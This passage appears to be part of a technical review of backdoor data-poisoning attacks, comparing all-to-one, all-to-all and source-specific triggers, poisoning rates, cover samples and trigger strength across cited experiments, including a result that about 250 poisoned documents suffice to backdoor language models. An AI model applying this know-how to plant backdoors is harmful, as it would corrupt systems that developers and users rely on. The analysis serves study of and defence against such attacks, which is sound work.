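where A, B and D do not depend on α. It rises at first, peaks at α = √(B/D) and then falls. A weak training trigger gives the classifier little to learn from. A very strong one makes the poisoned examples so easy to separate that a small weight is enough, since doubling α produces the same score with half the weight. The test trigger has not become any stronger, so it moves the score less. Flynn and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in a ResNet-18, a standard deep image network, trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% poison. Clean accuracy went up with the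 strength of the training trigger, because poisoned examples that are easy to separate interfere less with learning the real classes.

The derivation assumes that v is nearly orthogonal to μ, both in the original space and after the data's covariance stretches it. This lets the classifier adjust its weight on the trigger almost independently of its weight on the class signal. Flynn and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that random directions in high dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal, and that corner patches are not designed to resemble a class. In their calculation for the two CIFAR-10 classes, the trigger and its overlap with the class signal together accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the score. A linear classifier can only add the two signals, whereas a nonlinear network could combine them in other ways even if they were orthogonal. With two classes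 and poisoned examples taken from the non-target class, an all-to-one attack is the same as a source-specific attack with one source. Flynn and colleagues leave problems with more classes to future work.

In their formula, A and D are both proportional to φ when φ is small, so the largest weight the attacker can obtain is proportional to √φ. With a tenth as much poison, the attacker would therefore need a test trigger about 3.2 times as strong to move the score as far.

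Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, found the same square-root law for linear models that use one trigger strength throughout, and a fourth-root law for a model that can learn a feature. They added a single neuron, (β/2)(u·x)², to a linear classifier. If u points along the trigger, the squared term grows as α² on triggered inputs. Training sets β in proportion to πα², where π is the poisoned share of the source class, so the neuron shifts the score in proportion to πα⁴, compared with πα² in the linear model. To keep the attack equally successful with a hundredth of the poison, the linear model needs a trigger ten times as strong, while the model with the extra neuron needs one only 3.2 times as strong. With the means and covariances of MNIST's 3s and 8s, π = 1% and α = 1, the attack succeeded 15% of the time on the linear model and 97% of the time on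 the model with the extra neuron.

A neuron that squares its input could in principle represent a conjunction of class and trigger, because the square of a class signal plus a trigger signal contains the product of the two. Seddik and Seddik's theory doesn't use this possibility. In their theory, the vector u responds as strongly as possible to the trigger, so if the trigger is unrelated to the class signal, u·x doesn't depend on the class. The payload has two classes and one target, as in Flynn and colleagues' model. Feature learning reduces the number of poisoned examples needed here by building a better standalone trigger feature.

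### Learning order and model complexity

These results mostly describe the model at the end of training. *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li and Liu, 2024) follows a two-layer network during training, again with two classes and one target. Each artificial image consists of patches, one of which contains one of K useful features. The trigger replaces a background patch, and the trigger and the features are all orthogonal to one another. Each feature appears in about n/K images, and the trigger appears in m poisoned ones. The network learns the trigger first, and still learns the features afterwards, if m‖v‖² is well above n/K, where ‖v‖ is the length of the trigger relative to a feature. A dataset with many different features is easier to attack because fewer images contain each one.

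Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) tested how model complexity affects backdoor learning in *Backdoor Learning Curves*. They gradually raised the weight on the poisoned examples' loss from 0 to 1 and plotted the loss on triggered test images. A steep fall means the model learns the backdoor easily. The curves fell faster with more poison, larger or more visible triggers, and weaker regularisation. Some strongly regularised models classified clean images well but failed to learn the backdoor, which the researchers attribute to the extra complexity a backdoor adds to the decision function. Larger networks also learned the backdoor better. On ten classes of ImageNet photographs with 5% poison, a ResNet-18 assigned the attacker's label to 42% of triggered images after ten epochs (passes through the training data), compared with 72% for the larger ResNet-50.

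If a simple backdoor already needs spare complexity, a class-dependent one might need more. Cinà and colleagues come closest to testing this, because their attacker labels images of class i as i + 1. For the digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, though, they gave each class its own trigger, explaining that linear models can't associate one trigger with two classes. The cycle of inequalities leads to the same restriction. With a separate trigger for each class, the trigger alone determines the label, so the model doesn't have to combine it with the input's class. The study also has no all-to-one attack for comparison, and it reports measurements without proving how many examples an attacker needs.

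### Ten rules from a hundred images

None of these works proves how many poisoned examples a single trigger needs when its label depends on the source class. The cycle argument rules out a fixed addition to the logits, but it doesn't establish how many examples a network needs to learn something else. The claim that conjunctions need more poison is an inference from proofs for the simple case, which rely on the trigger acting alone, and from the exclusive-or results, whose training data are quite different from a poisoned set of photographs.

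All-to-all attacks could also need more poison for a simpler reason. Suppose the attacker can alter 100 of the 50,000 training images, a poisoning rate of 0.2%. With an all-to-one payload, the model learns the same rule from all 100, that the white square means label 0. With an all-to-all payload, it learns from about ten images that a cat with the square is a deer, from ten others that a ship with the square is a truck, and so on for ten rules. The sample-splitting explanation is that all-to-all attacks do worse because each rule has a tenth of the examples. Xiang and colleagues' decomposition leads naturally to this explanation. If the exchange rates above applied to each rule separately, the square would have to be between 1.8 and 3.2 times as strong to make up for having fewer examples per rule.

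The number of poisoned images per rule may matter more than their share of the training set. In Li and Liu's experiments on MNIST, 200 poisoned images produced a success rate of 69% in a training set of 2,000 and 99% in a set of 10,000, even though their share fell from 10% to 2%. The larger set may also have helped by giving the network more updates per epoch. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models trained on far more clean text, while 100 documents were not enough. Both results concern a single malicious behaviour, so they suggest that a low overall poisoning rate need not prevent a model from learning a backdoor, but that having only ten examples per rule might.

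According to the conjunction explanation, an all-to-all rule is harder to learn than a simple one even with the same number of examples, because the network has to combine the square with the class. This explanation is easy to confuse with the one about splitting the examples among classes, since an all-to-one attack also takes only about 11 of its 100 images from each of the nine source classes. The all-to-one attack has an advantage because a poisoned ship helps the network learn what to do with a poisoned cat, as both have label 0. Under the all-to-all payload, the ship strengthens the link between the square and "truck", which is the wrong label for the cat. All 100 images can still help the network learn to detect the square, so the examples are only partly split.

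A fair test would compare the all-to-all attack with ten different triggers, each with its own target label and ten poisoned images from a mixture of classes. Both attacks have ten examples per rule, but only the shared trigger requires the model to combine the trigger with the input's class. If the all-to-all attack did worse, sample splitting could not be the reason. In a source-specific attack that puts the square on 100 cats and labels them all as trucks, every example teaches the same rule, so sample splitting should not reduce success on cats. Keeping the square from affecting ships and dogs is a separate difficulty, and if half of the 100 images are used as cover samples, only 50 are left to teach the change of label.

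Spreading a fixed number of poisoned examples across more source classes can weaken an attack even when there is only one target. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) studies attackers who change only the labels of training images. With 300 altered labels on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 54.9% of triggered images when trucks were the only source class, but on 28.0% when all nine non-target classes were sources. With 1,500 labels, the figures were 99.8% and 95.6%. With 150, the attack did better with all nine sources (17.2%) than with trucks alone (12.4%). The single-source and nine-source success rates were measured on different test images, but both attacks used a single target, so permuted labels cannot explain the gap at 300.

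Sample splitting also can't explain why Wang and colleagues' attack works better when similar classes share a target. Across 200 random groupings, all with two targets and 0.5% poison, the similarity of classes sharing a target had a correlation of 0.51 with attack success.

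## Experiments that vary which classes are poisoned

When a source-specific attack has a single target label, sample splitting can't make it harder, so any difficulty must come from limiting the label change to certain classes. Tang and colleagues provide the best evidence on this. In two experiments on traffic signs, they varied the number of classes the poisoned images came from, and then the number of cover samples.

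### From one source class to ten

Both experiments used GTSRB, a collection of German road-sign photographs with 43 classes and about 39,000 training images. The network had six convolutional and two dense layers. For each source class, Tang and colleagues pasted a small box onto 200 random images and changed their labels to class 0. They used no cover samples and averaged each result over five repetitions.

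In the smallest attack, the poisoned images were 200 images from a single class, or 0.5% of the training set. The network gave the target label to 99.6% of triggered images from that class and to 54.6% of triggered images from all classes. Tang and colleagues also pasted the box onto random images that belonged to no class, and the network gave 98.7% of them the target label.

They then enlarged the attack in two ways, by taking more images from the same class or by adding 200 images from each further class. This table gives the share of triggered images from all classes that received the target label:

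| Poisoned images | All from one source class | 200 from each source class |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 54.6% | 54.6% (1 class) |
| 400 | 56.7% | 69.6% (2 classes) |
| 600 | 59.9% | 74.9% (3 classes) |
| 800 | – | 78.2% (4 classes) |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 83.1% (5 classes) |
| 2,000 | 67.1% | 95.8% (10 classes) |

The success rate on the source classes stayed between 98.6% and 99.7% throughout, and the trigger-only rate never fell below 98.7%. Only the effect on other classes changed much. Using ten times as many images from one class raised the overall share by 12.5 points, while adding 200 images from a second class raised it by 15 points.

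The overall share is higher in the second column partly because it includes more source classes, where nearly every image changes label. We can roughly remove this effect by assuming that the test images divide equally among the 43 classes and that triggered images of the target class keep their label. Under these assumptions, 2,000 poisoned images from one class changed the label of about 66% of triggered images outside the source and target classes. When the 2,000 images came from ten classes, the figure was about 95%, although the 32 remaining classes had never carried the box in training.

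An attacker who wants an all-to-one backdoor evidently doesn't need to poison every class. Gu and colleagues' "single target" backdoors may likewise have made the network misclassify many triggered images of the other eight digits as the target digit.

### Why some signs resisted the trigger

A network that had learned only the combination "this sign with a box on it" would not be expected to put a random picture with a box in class 0. Tang and colleagues conclude that the network probably recognises the trigger separately from the object and uses it as another way to reach the target label. The results on trigger-only images strongly support this. But the box did not always override the rest of the image. With 200 poisoned images from one class, it failed on nearly half of the real signs. The outcome depended partly on the sign's class, although the training data contained no boxed image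 with a correct label.

A fixed addition to the logits can produce this pattern. If the clean logits are again 10 and 0, and training adjusts only the amounts the box adds to each logit, then cross-entropy loss on poisoned images from one source class raises the target's logit and lowers the source's at the same rate. For the target to lead by 5 on those images, the two changes must total 15, so the box adds 7.5 to the target and subtracts 7.5 from the source. A random picture has no strong logit, so the target's easily becomes the largest. On a sign from another class, the true label's logit stays at 10, above the target's 7.5. Logits for real signs vary around these values, so the box changes the predicted label of a sign from another class only when the true label leads the target by less than 7.5.

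With m source classes, every poisoned image raises the target's logit, but only one in m lowers the logit of any particular source. The target's logit therefore accounts for m/(m + 1) of the 15, which is 7.5 with one source class, 10 with two, 12.5 with five and 13.6 with ten. The measured shares rise in the same order, from 54.6% to 69.6%, 83.1% and 95.8%. Extra images from the same class should have much less effect, because the push from each poisoned image shrinks exponentially as the target's lead grows. Over the same number of passes through the data, ten times as many images extend the lead by about ln 10, or 2.3, and only half of that goes to the target's logit.

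The additive model therefore fits the results, but so does the entanglement account. When all the poisoned images show the same sign, both the box and the sign's features accompany the changed label, and a network might rely partly on each. When the images show ten different signs, only the box is common to all of them. The entanglement account therefore also predicts that more varied source classes make the trigger more general. To fit the trigger-only result, it has to allow that the box alone is enough to determine the label of a picture with no competing class.

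Measurements on individual images could distinguish the two explanations, but class averages can't. If the effect is additive, the box should change the logits by the same amount on every sign, and the signs that keep their label should be those whose true label had the largest lead over the target. If the network relies on source-class features, signs that resemble the source class should change label more often than expected from that lead.

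Both accounts assume that evidence for the true class competes with the trigger. In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) found some independent support for this in face recognition, using ordinary objects such as sunglasses as triggers. For one target person, they compared two source people by how well an unpoisoned network recognised each of them wearing the trigger. The network's average loss was 0.69 on the first person, equivalent to a probability of about 50% for the right name, and 0.004 on the second, equivalent to more than 99%. The backdoor succeeded on 99.0% of the first person's triggered images and 86.8% of the second's. The comparison covers only two people, but as expected, the backdoor worked better on the person the unpoisoned network recognised less well.

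### What cover samples change

In the second experiment, Tang and colleagues put the box on about 800 images from one source class, 2% of the training set, and gave them the target label. They then added cover samples in steps of 0.1% of the training set. The false-trigger rate fell quickly at first and then levelled off:

| Cover samples | Success on the source class | False-trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
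| 0.1% | 97.0% | 12.1% |
| 0.2% | 96.9% | 8.5% |
| 0.4% | 98.0% | 6.0% |
| 0.6% | 97.0% | 4.8% |
| 0.8% | 97.2% | 4.7% |
| 1.0% | 98.0% | 4.7% |

The first 0.1% of cover samples, only about 40 images, had by far the largest effect. Judging from the earlier attacks with 600 and 1,000 images, 800 images from one class would have moved about 60% of non-source images to the target class without any cover samples. With these covers, the figure was 12.1%. Forty covers provide at most about one example for each of the 41 classes that are neither source nor target, so the network must have generalised from them to signs it had never seen with a box.

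Cover samples have this effect because the trigger-only rule misclassifies them. With 40 covers and 800 attack images, the rule fails on only about one boxed image in 21. But once the network classifies the attack images correctly, they contribute little to the loss, while each cover it still puts in class 0 contributes a lot. Further training then mostly corrects the errors on covers.

The additive model also explains why the attack still succeeded on the source class. Training on the covers penalises the box for raising the target's logit but not for lowering the source's, because no cover shows the source class. Training can therefore replace additions of +7.5 and −7.5 with, for example, +3 and −12. The target still leads by 5 on boxed images of the source, and a boxed sign from another class now keeps its label if its true label led the target by at least 3. This works only if no third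 label scores above 3 on the source images, which is probably more often true of road signs than of photographs of animals. Benz and colleagues found the same dataset the easiest for class-selective adversarial patterns.

Tang and colleagues say that covers force the network to learn "a more complicated 'misclassification rule'" that requires the trigger and the source class together. The network behaved that way, but the success and false-trigger rates don't show whether it formed a conjunction internally. Their plots of internal representations, where attack images are mixed in with normal images of the target class, are more direct evidence on this. Repeating the trigger-only test on these networks would also help. With additions of +3 and −12, the box would still send most random pictures to class 0, whereas a network with a true conjunction would send them there only if the source sign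 were also present.

The false-trigger rate may also overstate how often the backdoor fired on other classes. Tang and colleagues describe it as the share of triggered images from those classes that the network misclassified. If this counts every wrong label, and not just the target, it includes ordinary errors. The same networks misclassified between 3.1% and 4.0% of clean test images, so only about one percentage point of the final 4.7% rate would be due to the backdoor.

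Restricting the attack to one source class lowered its success rate only slightly in this experiment, from above 99% to between 96% and 98%, and required the attacker to alter at most 400 additional images. The difficulty was limiting the trigger's effect on other classes. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, note that ordinary attacks with one source and one target have high rates of this "collateral damage", which they also reduce with cover samples.

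Dao and colleagues obtained a similar result without putting a visible trigger in the training set. Their attacker adds faint noise to correctly labelled pictures of the target person, so that the network's features for those pictures resemble its features for the source person wearing the trigger. The false-trigger rate was 12.5% with a fake beard and 13.9% with sunglasses. Dao and colleagues then added terms to the loss that the attacker minimises when computing the noise. These terms favour the correct name and disfavour the target's when anyone other than the source person wears the trigger. The false-trigger rates fell to 3.9% and 2.5%, and success stayed at 98.7% and 97.5%.

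The added terms made the backdoor more selective about who wore the trigger, but not about which object they wore. In the fake-beard attack, about half of the source person's pictures with a similar-looking object activated the backdoor, both before and after the change. The terms provided counterexamples of other people wearing the trigger, but none of the source person wearing a different object.

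### When selectivity costs more

*CASSOCK* reports less favourable results for source-specific attacks. Its baseline was a standard attack with one source class, one target class and the same trigger on attack images and cover samples, with results averaged over six choices of classes. It then tested a variant with a faint trigger on the attack images and an opaque one on the cover samples. According to the paper, the attacker uses the opaque trigger at test time.

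| Data | Standard attack: success | Standard attack: false triggers | Faint training trigger: success | Faint training trigger: false triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.2% | 5.6% | 99.1% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.8% | 13.7% | 95.3% | 1.5% |
| Road signs | 93.4% | 15.1% | 95.9% | 2.3% |
| Faces | 48.7% | 0% | 86.1% | 0% |

The standard attack on road signs did worse than Tang and colleagues' version on both measures, although the dataset was the same. The networks were different, and the amount of poison probably was too. *CASSOCK* took its attack images from 5% of the source class. An average class in this dataset has about 900 training images, so *CASSOCK* would have used about 46 attack images, compared with Tang and colleagues' 800. With so few examples, a network could learn a backdoor poorly whatever its payload.

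*CASSOCK* also varied the numbers of attack images and cover samples on CIFAR-10. More attack images raised both the success rate and the false-trigger rate, and more cover samples lowered both. Tang and colleagues' covers reduced false triggering without a visible loss of success, probably because the source class is more distinct from the others among road signs than among CIFAR-10 photographs. *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023), which hides pictures of one person inside pictures of another, also reports that more covers reduce triggering on non-source faces.

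The trade-off is most severe in the face-recognition result, with no false triggers but success on fewer than half of the source images. *CASSOCK* suggests that the task is complex and that the network has difficulty learning opposite effects for the same pair of sunglasses. A shortage of data may also explain the result. The dataset has 13,233 pictures of 5,749 people, a little over two each, so one source person can supply few attack images unless the attacker picks someone with unusually many photographs.

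Training with the faint trigger improved success on every dataset and reduced false triggers wherever there were any. It changed neither the payload nor the number of poisoned images, so the payload alone can't determine how severe the trade-off is. Suppose the faint box has half the effect of the opaque one. If the faint box has just enough effect to change a source image's label during training, the opaque box has twice the necessary effect on source images at test time. But the covers carried the opaque box in training, which limited its effect on other classes. A network could produce both effects with a conjunction or by suppressing the source's logit more strongly.

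When *CASSOCK* also tested the much deeper ResNet50 in place of its eight-layer network on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded slightly more often and false triggering fell. *CASSOCK* attributes this to the larger network's better features and greater capacity to learn. Better features alone might explain the improvement, because a network that separates the classes more widely leaves more room for a trigger to work only on the source classes, even if the trigger's effect is additive.

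Poor recognition of the classes probably explains much of the trade-off in *T-Backdoor*. With three source classes, its three types of trigger had success rates of 79% to 84% and false-trigger rates of 27% to 41%. The data were event-camera recordings of CIFAR-10 pictures, and the backdoored networks recognised only 50% to 54% of clean images from the source classes. An attack that worked only on correctly recognised source images could have succeeded on at most 54% of them, so at least a quarter of the source images must have received the target label even though the network misclassified them without the trigger. The network could have confused some of these with another source class, but a trigger that also gives unrecognised images the target label will tend to do the same to images from other classes. *T-Backdoor* concludes that source-specific attacks need a modified training procedure.

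Adding source classes to a source-specific attack makes it more like an all-to-one attack. In *CASSOCK*'s tests on CIFAR-10 and road signs, both the attack's success and false triggering rose with the number of source classes. This suggests that the network learns more behaviour that doesn't depend on the source class. The result agrees with the first traffic-sign experiment, although these attacks used cover samples to keep the trigger from working on other classes.

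### A backdoor that needs a picture and a word

*Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (Walmer, Sikka and colleagues, 2021) directly tested what happens when a backdoor should depend on two cues and one is easier to learn. In visual question answering, a network answers a question about a picture. The backdoor was meant to make the network answer "wallet" whenever the picture had a small patch in the middle and the question began with the word "consider". Neither cue was meant to have any effect alone.

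Walmer and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training data and divided it equally into three parts. One part had both the patch and the word, with the answer "wallet". The other two had only the patch or only the word, and kept their correct answers. These partly triggered examples serve the same purpose as cover samples. For comparison, they also trained networks on data with 1% fully triggered examples and no partly triggered ones. They averaged results over eight networks in each setting, and tried both a plain magenta patch and a patch optimised to be easy for the network to detect.

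| Patch | Partly triggered examples | "Wallet" with both cues | Word alone | Patch alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Plain | Yes | 78.5% | 22.7% | 0.05% |
| Optimised | No | 99.99% | 98.2% | 0.02% |
| Optimised | Yes | 98.3% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

When trained without the partly triggered examples, the networks learned the word and ignored the patch, even when the patch was easy to detect. An attacker who tested only inputs with both cues would have seen near-perfect success and might have believed the backdoor needed both. Walmer and colleagues think the networks preferred the word because it is a clearer signal. The word is a discrete symbol that is always the same, whereas the image first passes through a fixed object detector that never learned to recognise the patch and may distort or miss it.

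Signal clarity also explains why the counterexamples reduced success much more for the plain patch than for the optimised one. When the detector misses the plain patch, the rest of the network can't distinguish a fully triggered example from one with the word alone. The two have different answers, so the network can't get both right, and success falls while false triggering persists. More data helped only somewhat. With a tenth as much poison, the plain patch gave 66.7% success and 45.1% false triggering by the word alone, compared with 91.1% and 1.3% for the optimised patch. A source-specific attack has the same problem if the network often confuses the source class with others, as it did in *T-Backdoor*.

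Other experiments with two visible triggers found that requiring both need not make a backdoor less successful. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025), a backdoor that needed two triggers worked on 99.95% of faces that had both and 1.2% when either was missing, while backdoors with a single trigger worked on 99.19%. In *NNoculation* (2021), Veldanda, Liu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to respond to a red square together with a yellow triangle, and it did so on 99.9% of images with both shapes. As the visual question answering results show, that figure alone can't confirm that the network ignored each shape on its own.

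The comparison with source-specific backdoors is imperfect because the attacker adds both the patch and the word, so a network can ignore either without losing accuracy on clean inputs. It can't ignore an image's class in the same way. Class features are already available for the backdoor to use, and they also favour the correct label. This may be why the word alone worked on every question, while the box failed on almost half of all signs after a single class was poisoned. The poisoned questions were also varied, which makes that attack more like the one with ten source classes.

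A two-cue backdoor is also easier to implement than an all-to-all one. Suppose the correct answer's logit is 10 higher than the logit for "wallet", and the word and the patch each add 6 to the "wallet" logit. Neither cue alone changes the answer, but together they add 12, which is enough, so the network doesn't need a separate internal feature for the combination. Without counterexamples, nothing in training keeps the word's contribution below 10. Adding fixed amounts to the logits can't produce an all-to-all payload in this way.

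## Experiments that vary the number of target labels and the poisoning rate

Wang and colleagues tested how the number of target labels and the poisoning rate affect a backdoor. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using the same 3-by-3 white square as the trigger in every attack. With ten targets, they shifted each label by one, as is usual, and with fewer, they assigned classes to targets at random. At the lowest poisoning rate in the table, 0.2%, the attacker alters 100 of the 50,000 training images.

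| Target labels | Average images per target at 0.2% | Success at 0.2% | Success at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 87.8% | 97.4% |
| 2 | 50 | under 72% | 89.2% |
| 5 | 20 | 50.7% | 87.6% |
| 10 | 10 | 43.8% | 86.7% |

At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, the attack with ten targets succeeded half as often as the attack with one, a gap of 44 points. At 5%, the gap was under 11 points. Much of the ten-target attack's improvement came by 0.5%, where it succeeded 75.9% of the time with about 25 poisoned images per class instead of 10.

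Attacks with several targets fail more often, possibly because the poisoned samples are split among the targets or because the network must learn a harder rule that combines the trigger with the class. The network may also mistake the image's class and so choose the wrong target.

Splitting the poisoned samples among more labels can't explain the whole pattern. At a 5% poisoning rate, adding a second target lowers attack success by 8.2 points, while adding the next eight lowers it by only 2.5 more. With two targets at that rate, each label has about 1,250 poisoned images, more than twelve times as many as the one-target attack has at 0.2%, yet success is only 1.4 points higher. Once there is more than one target, the target label depends on the image's class, so errors in recognizing that class begin to lower attack success.

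Attack success at low poisoning rates also depends heavily on the set-up. Yang and colleagues used the same type of network and dataset with a different optimiser, and their all-to-one attack succeeded 99.92% of the time at a rate of 0.1%, or about 50 images. Wang and colleagues needed far more poisoned images to come close to that. Wang and colleagues' results show how success changes with the number of targets in one set-up, but they don't establish the minimum number of images an attacker needs.

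### Clean accuracy as a ceiling

If a network mistakes a triggered image of a cat for a dog, an all-to-all backdoor should give it the target label for dogs, so the attack fails. The success rate of an all-to-all attack should therefore not be much higher than the network's accuracy on clean images. An all-to-one backdoor has no such limit, because cats and dogs have the same target label. The all-to-all limit is approximate, since a misclassified image can still get the attacker's intended label by chance. It also doesn't apply if the attacker uses the true label to choose a different trigger for each image, because the network can then get the class from the trigger.

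The all-to-all network that Gu and colleagues trained on handwritten digits fits this prediction, with an error of 0.56% on triggered images and 0.48% on clean ones. This is weak support on its own, because clean accuracy was about 99.5% and almost any successful attack would have a success rate close to that. The errors on individual digits add a little more support. Nines were the hardest digit, with an error of 0.99% both with and without the trigger. Across all ten digits, clean and triggered error rates correlate at about 0.74, although each rate is based on ten mistakes or fewer. By contrast, in the attacks that relabelled one digit as one other digit, the error on triggered images never exceeded 0.09%, so those networks could give a triggered nine its target label more reliably than they could recognise an ordinary nine.

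CIFAR-10 leaves more room between clean accuracy and 100%. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) trained a second network to generate a different trigger for each image. The generator receives the image but not its label, so it must infer the class from the same pixels as the classifier, and the ceiling should still apply. *WaNet* (2021) describes an attack that slightly warps the whole image instead of adding a pattern. Its experiments include a harder task, classifying face photographs into eight classes by make-up, smiling and whether the mouth is open.

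| Attack and data | Clean accuracy | All-to-all success | All-to-one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Tran, digits | 99.5% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Nguyen and Tran, CIFAR-10 | 94.5% | 93.2% | 99.3% |
| Nguyen and Tran, road signs | 98.9% | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| *WaNet*, digits | 99.4% | 95.9% | near 100% |
| *WaNet*, CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 93.4% | near 100% |
| *WaNet*, road signs | 99.4% | 98.3% | near 100% |
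| *WaNet*, faces | 78.7% | 78.6% | near 100% |

The clean accuracies come from the all-to-all networks. In every row, all-to-all success is slightly below clean accuracy, while all-to-one success is at or above it. The faces are the most useful case because the network misclassifies more than a fifth of clean photographs and all-to-all success drops by almost the same amount. Recognition errors therefore account for nearly all of the loss on faces. *WaNet* instead attributes the lower success of all-to-all attacks to the target varying from input to input.

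Only the warped digits fall clearly below the ceiling, by 3.5 points, and the warp itself may be part of the reason. When *WaNet* tested the same network on digits with random warps, which should keep their true labels, accuracy was 94.3%, about five points below the clean figure. Either warping makes digits harder to recognise, or the network responds to random warps as it does to the attacker's. For a trigger that alters the whole image, clean accuracy may therefore overstate how well the network recognises triggered images.

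*Impart* (2024) calls all-to-all success rates on CIFAR-10 unsatisfactory, citing about 94% for WaNet and for LIRA and WB, two attacks that use knowledge of the model. A network with the clean accuracy in the table could hardly exceed that rate unless it learned to recognise the photographs better.

The CIFAR-10 results also show that the trigger's effect in *WaNet* was not a fixed addition to the logits. By the cycle argument, a fixed addition could reach a success rate of at most about 91% on these networks, and *WaNet* reported 93.4%. Wang and colleagues' 86.7% is below that limit, so it doesn't rule out a fixed addition in their networks.

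Nguyen and Tran also ran an experiment that changes recognition without changing training. They blurred the test images or reduced their number of colours before giving them to trained networks.

| Treatment of test images | Clean accuracy, all-to-all network | All-to-all success | All-to-one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 93.2% | 99.3% |
| Colours reduced to 3 bits | 86.6% | 85.4% | 98.8% |
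| Light smoothing | 68.4% | 66.6% | 99.6% |
| Heavier smoothing | 34.8% | 35.3% | 99.7% |
| Colours reduced to 1 bit | 28.2% | 25.2% | 89.9% |

As smoothing reduced clean accuracy, all-to-all success stayed within about three points of it. The all-to-one network's clean accuracy fell to a similar extent, reaching 35.2% under heavier smoothing, but its backdoor kept working, so the triggers evidently survived the blurring. Each network had finished training before the test, so sample splitting and the difficulty of learning the rule can't explain the contrast between clean and degraded images. This is the clearest evidence that an all-to-all backdoor uses the same class recognition as the clean task.

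The evidence would be stronger still if the backdoor failed on the same images that the network misclassifies without a trigger. Two equal percentages could come from different images, and none of these papers compares the errors image by image.

### What remains after recognition errors

Recognition errors limit attack success however much data is poisoned, so the gap between the payloads should shrink but not close as the poisoning rate rises. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports figures that can be used to check this. They give the success of both payloads at four poisoning rates, before the paper's backdoor removal method is applied, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a 3-by-3 checkerboard trigger.

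The baseline for comparison assumes that an all-to-all network detects the trigger as reliably as the all-to-one network trained at the same poisoning rate, and recognises the class as reliably as it does on clean images. If nothing else goes wrong, its success rate should be the product of these two percentages. At a poisoning rate of 1%, for example, that is 98.2% of 92.6%, or 90.9%.

| Poisoning rate | All-to-one success | Clean accuracy, all-to-all network | Expected all-to-all success | Actual all-to-all success | Difference |
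|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.2% | 92.6% | 90.9% | 82.4% | 8.5 points |
| 5% | 99.6% | 92.0% | 91.6% | 88.9% | 2.7 points |
| 10% | 99.9% | 91.8% | 91.7% | 90.0% | 1.7 points |
| 20% | 100.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 91.1% | 0.5 points |

Photographs that the network misclassifies anyway lower all-to-all success by about eight points at every poisoning rate. The rest of the gap between all-to-one and all-to-all success must come from sample splitting or the harder rule. It almost disappears by a poisoning rate of 20%, where the total gap is 8.9 points.

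For Wang and colleagues' results, where clean accuracy was 91.7%, the same calculation gives an expected success rate of 89.3% with ten targets and a poisoning rate of 5%, close to the actual 86.7%. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, the expected success rate is 80.5%, but the actual one was 43.8%. Recognition errors therefore explain most of the loss from using ten targets at the 5% poisoning rate, but only a small part of it at 0.2%.

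*Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022) also used ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and a 3-by-3 trigger. At poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, all-to-one success was 100% throughout, while all-to-all success was 90.8%, 92.6% and 93.5%, with clean accuracy between 94.2% and 94.8%. These figures reverse the 1% and 10% labels in the paper's table, which appear to be swapped. The row marked 1% repeats clean accuracies that the main results give for the default rate of 10%, and the text's description of another attack at 1% matches the row marked 10%. With this correction, all-to-all success again approaches clean accuracy as the poisoning rate rises, from four points below it at 1% to about one point below at 10%.

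These tables also allow a rough test of sample splitting. At a rate of 10%, an all-to-all attack has about 500 poisoned images for each label, as many as an all-to-one attack has in total at 1%. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, the all-to-one attack with 500 images succeeded 98.2% of the time. Multiplying that by the clean accuracy of the all-to-all network gives 90.1%, and the all-to-all attack actually succeeded 90.0% of the time. On this comparison, recognition errors and sample splitting explain all of the all-to-all attack's lower success rate, and the harder rule does not reduce it further.

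But this comparison favors the all-to-all attack. Although it has only 500 images per label, all 5,000 of its poisoned images carry the same checkerboard and can help the network learn to detect it. The all-to-one attack at 1% has only 500 images for learning both the checkerboard and the target label. Comparing the attacks at the same overall rate, as in the table, leaves a gap of 1.7 points unexplained, which may be due to splitting the images among labels or to the harder rule. So at a rate of 10%, the harder rule probably accounts for a drop of between zero and two points.

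The results from *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* suggest that splitting the poisoned images among target labels slightly lowers attack success. Since 500 poisoned images were enough for 100% all-to-one success, splitting shouldn't have reduced all-to-all success at a 10% poisoning rate below the clean accuracy of 94.6%. It was about one point lower, though chance variation between training runs could explain such a small difference.

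This method no longer works at low poisoning rates, where the unexplained loss is largest. Wang and colleagues' ten-target attack at 0.2% has ten poisoned images per label. The matching all-to-one attack would have ten poisoned images in total, a rate of 0.02%, but they tested no rate that low.

### Changing the targets but not their number

Wang and colleagues also changed which classes went to which targets while keeping the number of targets and the poisoning rate fixed. For the 200 random two-target groupings, they compared the attack's success with a measure of similarity between the classes within each group.

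The measure is the silhouette coefficient. For class i, let a be the average distance from its features to those of the other classes in its group, and b the average distance to the classes in the nearest other group. The coefficient for the class is

s(i) = (b − a) / max(a, b)

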